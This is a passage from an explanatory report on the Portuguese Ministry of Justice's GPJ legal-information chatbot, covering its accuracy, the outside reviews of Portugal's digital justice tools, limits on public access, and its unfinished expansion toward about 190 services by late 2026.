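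According to the OECD entry, the project measures its impact through pilot testing, analysis of user responses and continuous content updates. The entry gives no results from the first two, and updating content doesn't measure its effect. The British government was more open about its own experiment with a chatbot for GOV.UK, its main public website. According to a British blog post quoted in the Financial Gazette feature, the chatbot's answers "did not reach the highest level of accuracy" such a site needs. The quoted passage gives no error rate, but it does tell the public that the developers had checked accuracy and found it inadequate.

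### Were the changes a response to the mockery?

No source connects any of the changes to ridicule or complaints, and the ministry had planned much of the expansion early on. GovTech Justiça's project page, apparently written before the launch, already listed court services, alternative dispute resolution and registers as areas the GPJ would gradually cover. Company creation falls under registers, and criminal record certificates are a routine service of the court administration. User feedback fits the aim of "continuous learning" stated on the chatbot's page.

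The curated knowledge base and the expert checks are more likely to have been a reaction to bad answers, because the project page mentions neither. But both became ordinary practice for this kind of chatbot after 2023, so the ministry might well have adopted them without any criticism. Officials also seldom credit critics who mocked them, so their silence is only weak evidence that criticism played no part.

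In January 2026, the English page still had no clear warning that answers may be false, although adding one would have been the easiest response to public mockery. The page also seems to name the wrong model, so the missing warning may only show that nobody was maintaining the English text.

### What the outside reviews found

In May 2025, Dias and colleagues, writing for the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, described the GPJ as still experimental. They also found that digital justice had become a lower priority under the government that took office in April 2024. Existing projects continued because their funding programmes were still running. The GPJ was funded by the Recovery and Resilience Facility, which the EU set up during the COVID-19 pandemic, and The Financial Gazette puts the project's cost at €1.3 million. The facility makes its last payments by the end of 2026, which may be why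 the ministry chose that year as the target for the full version. That deadline also leaves open who will pay to keep the answers up to date afterwards.

The study's most serious criticism concerns five other tools:

- the online platform for legal aid requests
- software that removes names from court decisions
- videoconferencing in courts
- Magistratus, the judges' case management system
- RAL+, the platform for alternative dispute resolution.

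Dias and colleagues found that nobody had evaluated the effect of these tools on fundamental rights before, during or after their introduction. This was partly due to a belief that a tool that follows the law already protects people's rights. Nobody had assessed how well the tools worked either. The helpdesk was the main route for reporting technical problems.

The GPJ was not one of the five, so the finding doesn't necessarily apply to it. The same ministry was involved in several of these tools, which is a good reason to ask the DGPJ whether it assessed the GPJ but doesn't show that it didn't.

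Official progress reports can list tools that later prove unsatisfactory. In March 2024 the ministry's review included among its innovations a pilot of AI software for court decisions at an administrative court in the south. The plan was to extend the pilot to other courts in 2025, but Dias and colleagues report that the results were unsatisfactory and that the judicial councils had set up new working groups to develop replacements. The review's entry on the GPJ is much like its entry on the pilot, announcing the tool and describing its purpose. Dias and colleagues concluded that many of the tools in such official documents were unfinished and had not yet improved the justice system.

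The OECD's *Digital technologies and data for people-centred Justice in Portugal*, a chapter of a report on modernising the justice system, cites the GPJ as a sign that Portugal was investing in online legal information. But it also reports that people who answered the country's 2023 survey of legal needs did not name online access to legal information as their main source. Many people looking for information on alternative dispute resolution were calling a DGPJ telephone line instead. In 2022, 14 per cent of people in Portugal had never used the internet.

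The GPJ was new or not yet open when people answered the survey, so the result does not show how well the chatbot works. But it suggests that even an accurate GPJ would fail to reach many people who need help, especially older people and those on low incomes. The OECD recommended keeping other channels open alongside the online ones. Staff could also use the telephone line to improve the chatbot, by turning the words callers use to describe their disputes into test questions.

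### The GPJ in late 2026

In July 2026 the GPJ was still in beta. The ministry planned for it to cover all of the roughly 190 services on the ministry's portal by the end of the year, a stage the OECD entry calls "full production". The project had taken three years to cover five subjects, so this schedule was very ambitious.

The entry lists several practical difficulties. The technology is complex, and the ministry needs specialised support for maintenance, testing and the helpdesk. Information about justice services is varied and hard to organise. Several internal teams and outside suppliers have to work together on tasks such as correcting bugs and continuously testing the chatbot. It is unclear from the entry whether "bugs" include false statements of law or only software faults.

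Wider coverage will make maintenance harder. If the rules or fees for each of 190 services changed once a year, and staff took two weeks to update the knowledge base each time, an average of about seven services would be out of date at any moment (190 × 2/52). A larger collection also contains more similar passages, which makes a search more likely to pick the wrong procedure, as in the example of judicial separation.

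A limited search had found no announcement of the full version as of early December 2026, though it could have missed one. The chatbot is probably still online. The OECD entry and the Civic Tech Field Guide both list the project as active, although the Field Guide has too little information to rate how lively it is. Neither listing shows that the GPJ still answers questions, and neither does the January 2026 copy of the English page, which preserves the text around the chat window but no conversation.

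The government's new portal for AI in public services, IA.gov.pt, opened in July 2026. The announcement lists the gov.pt assistant among the tools already available but doesn't mention the GPJ. The list was only a selection, so the omission may mean nothing, or it may be because the GPJ is a test version. The ministry will have to decide how the two chatbots fit together. The gov.pt assistant covers a much wider range of public services, and a person who wants a divorce has no obvious way to know which chatbot to ask.
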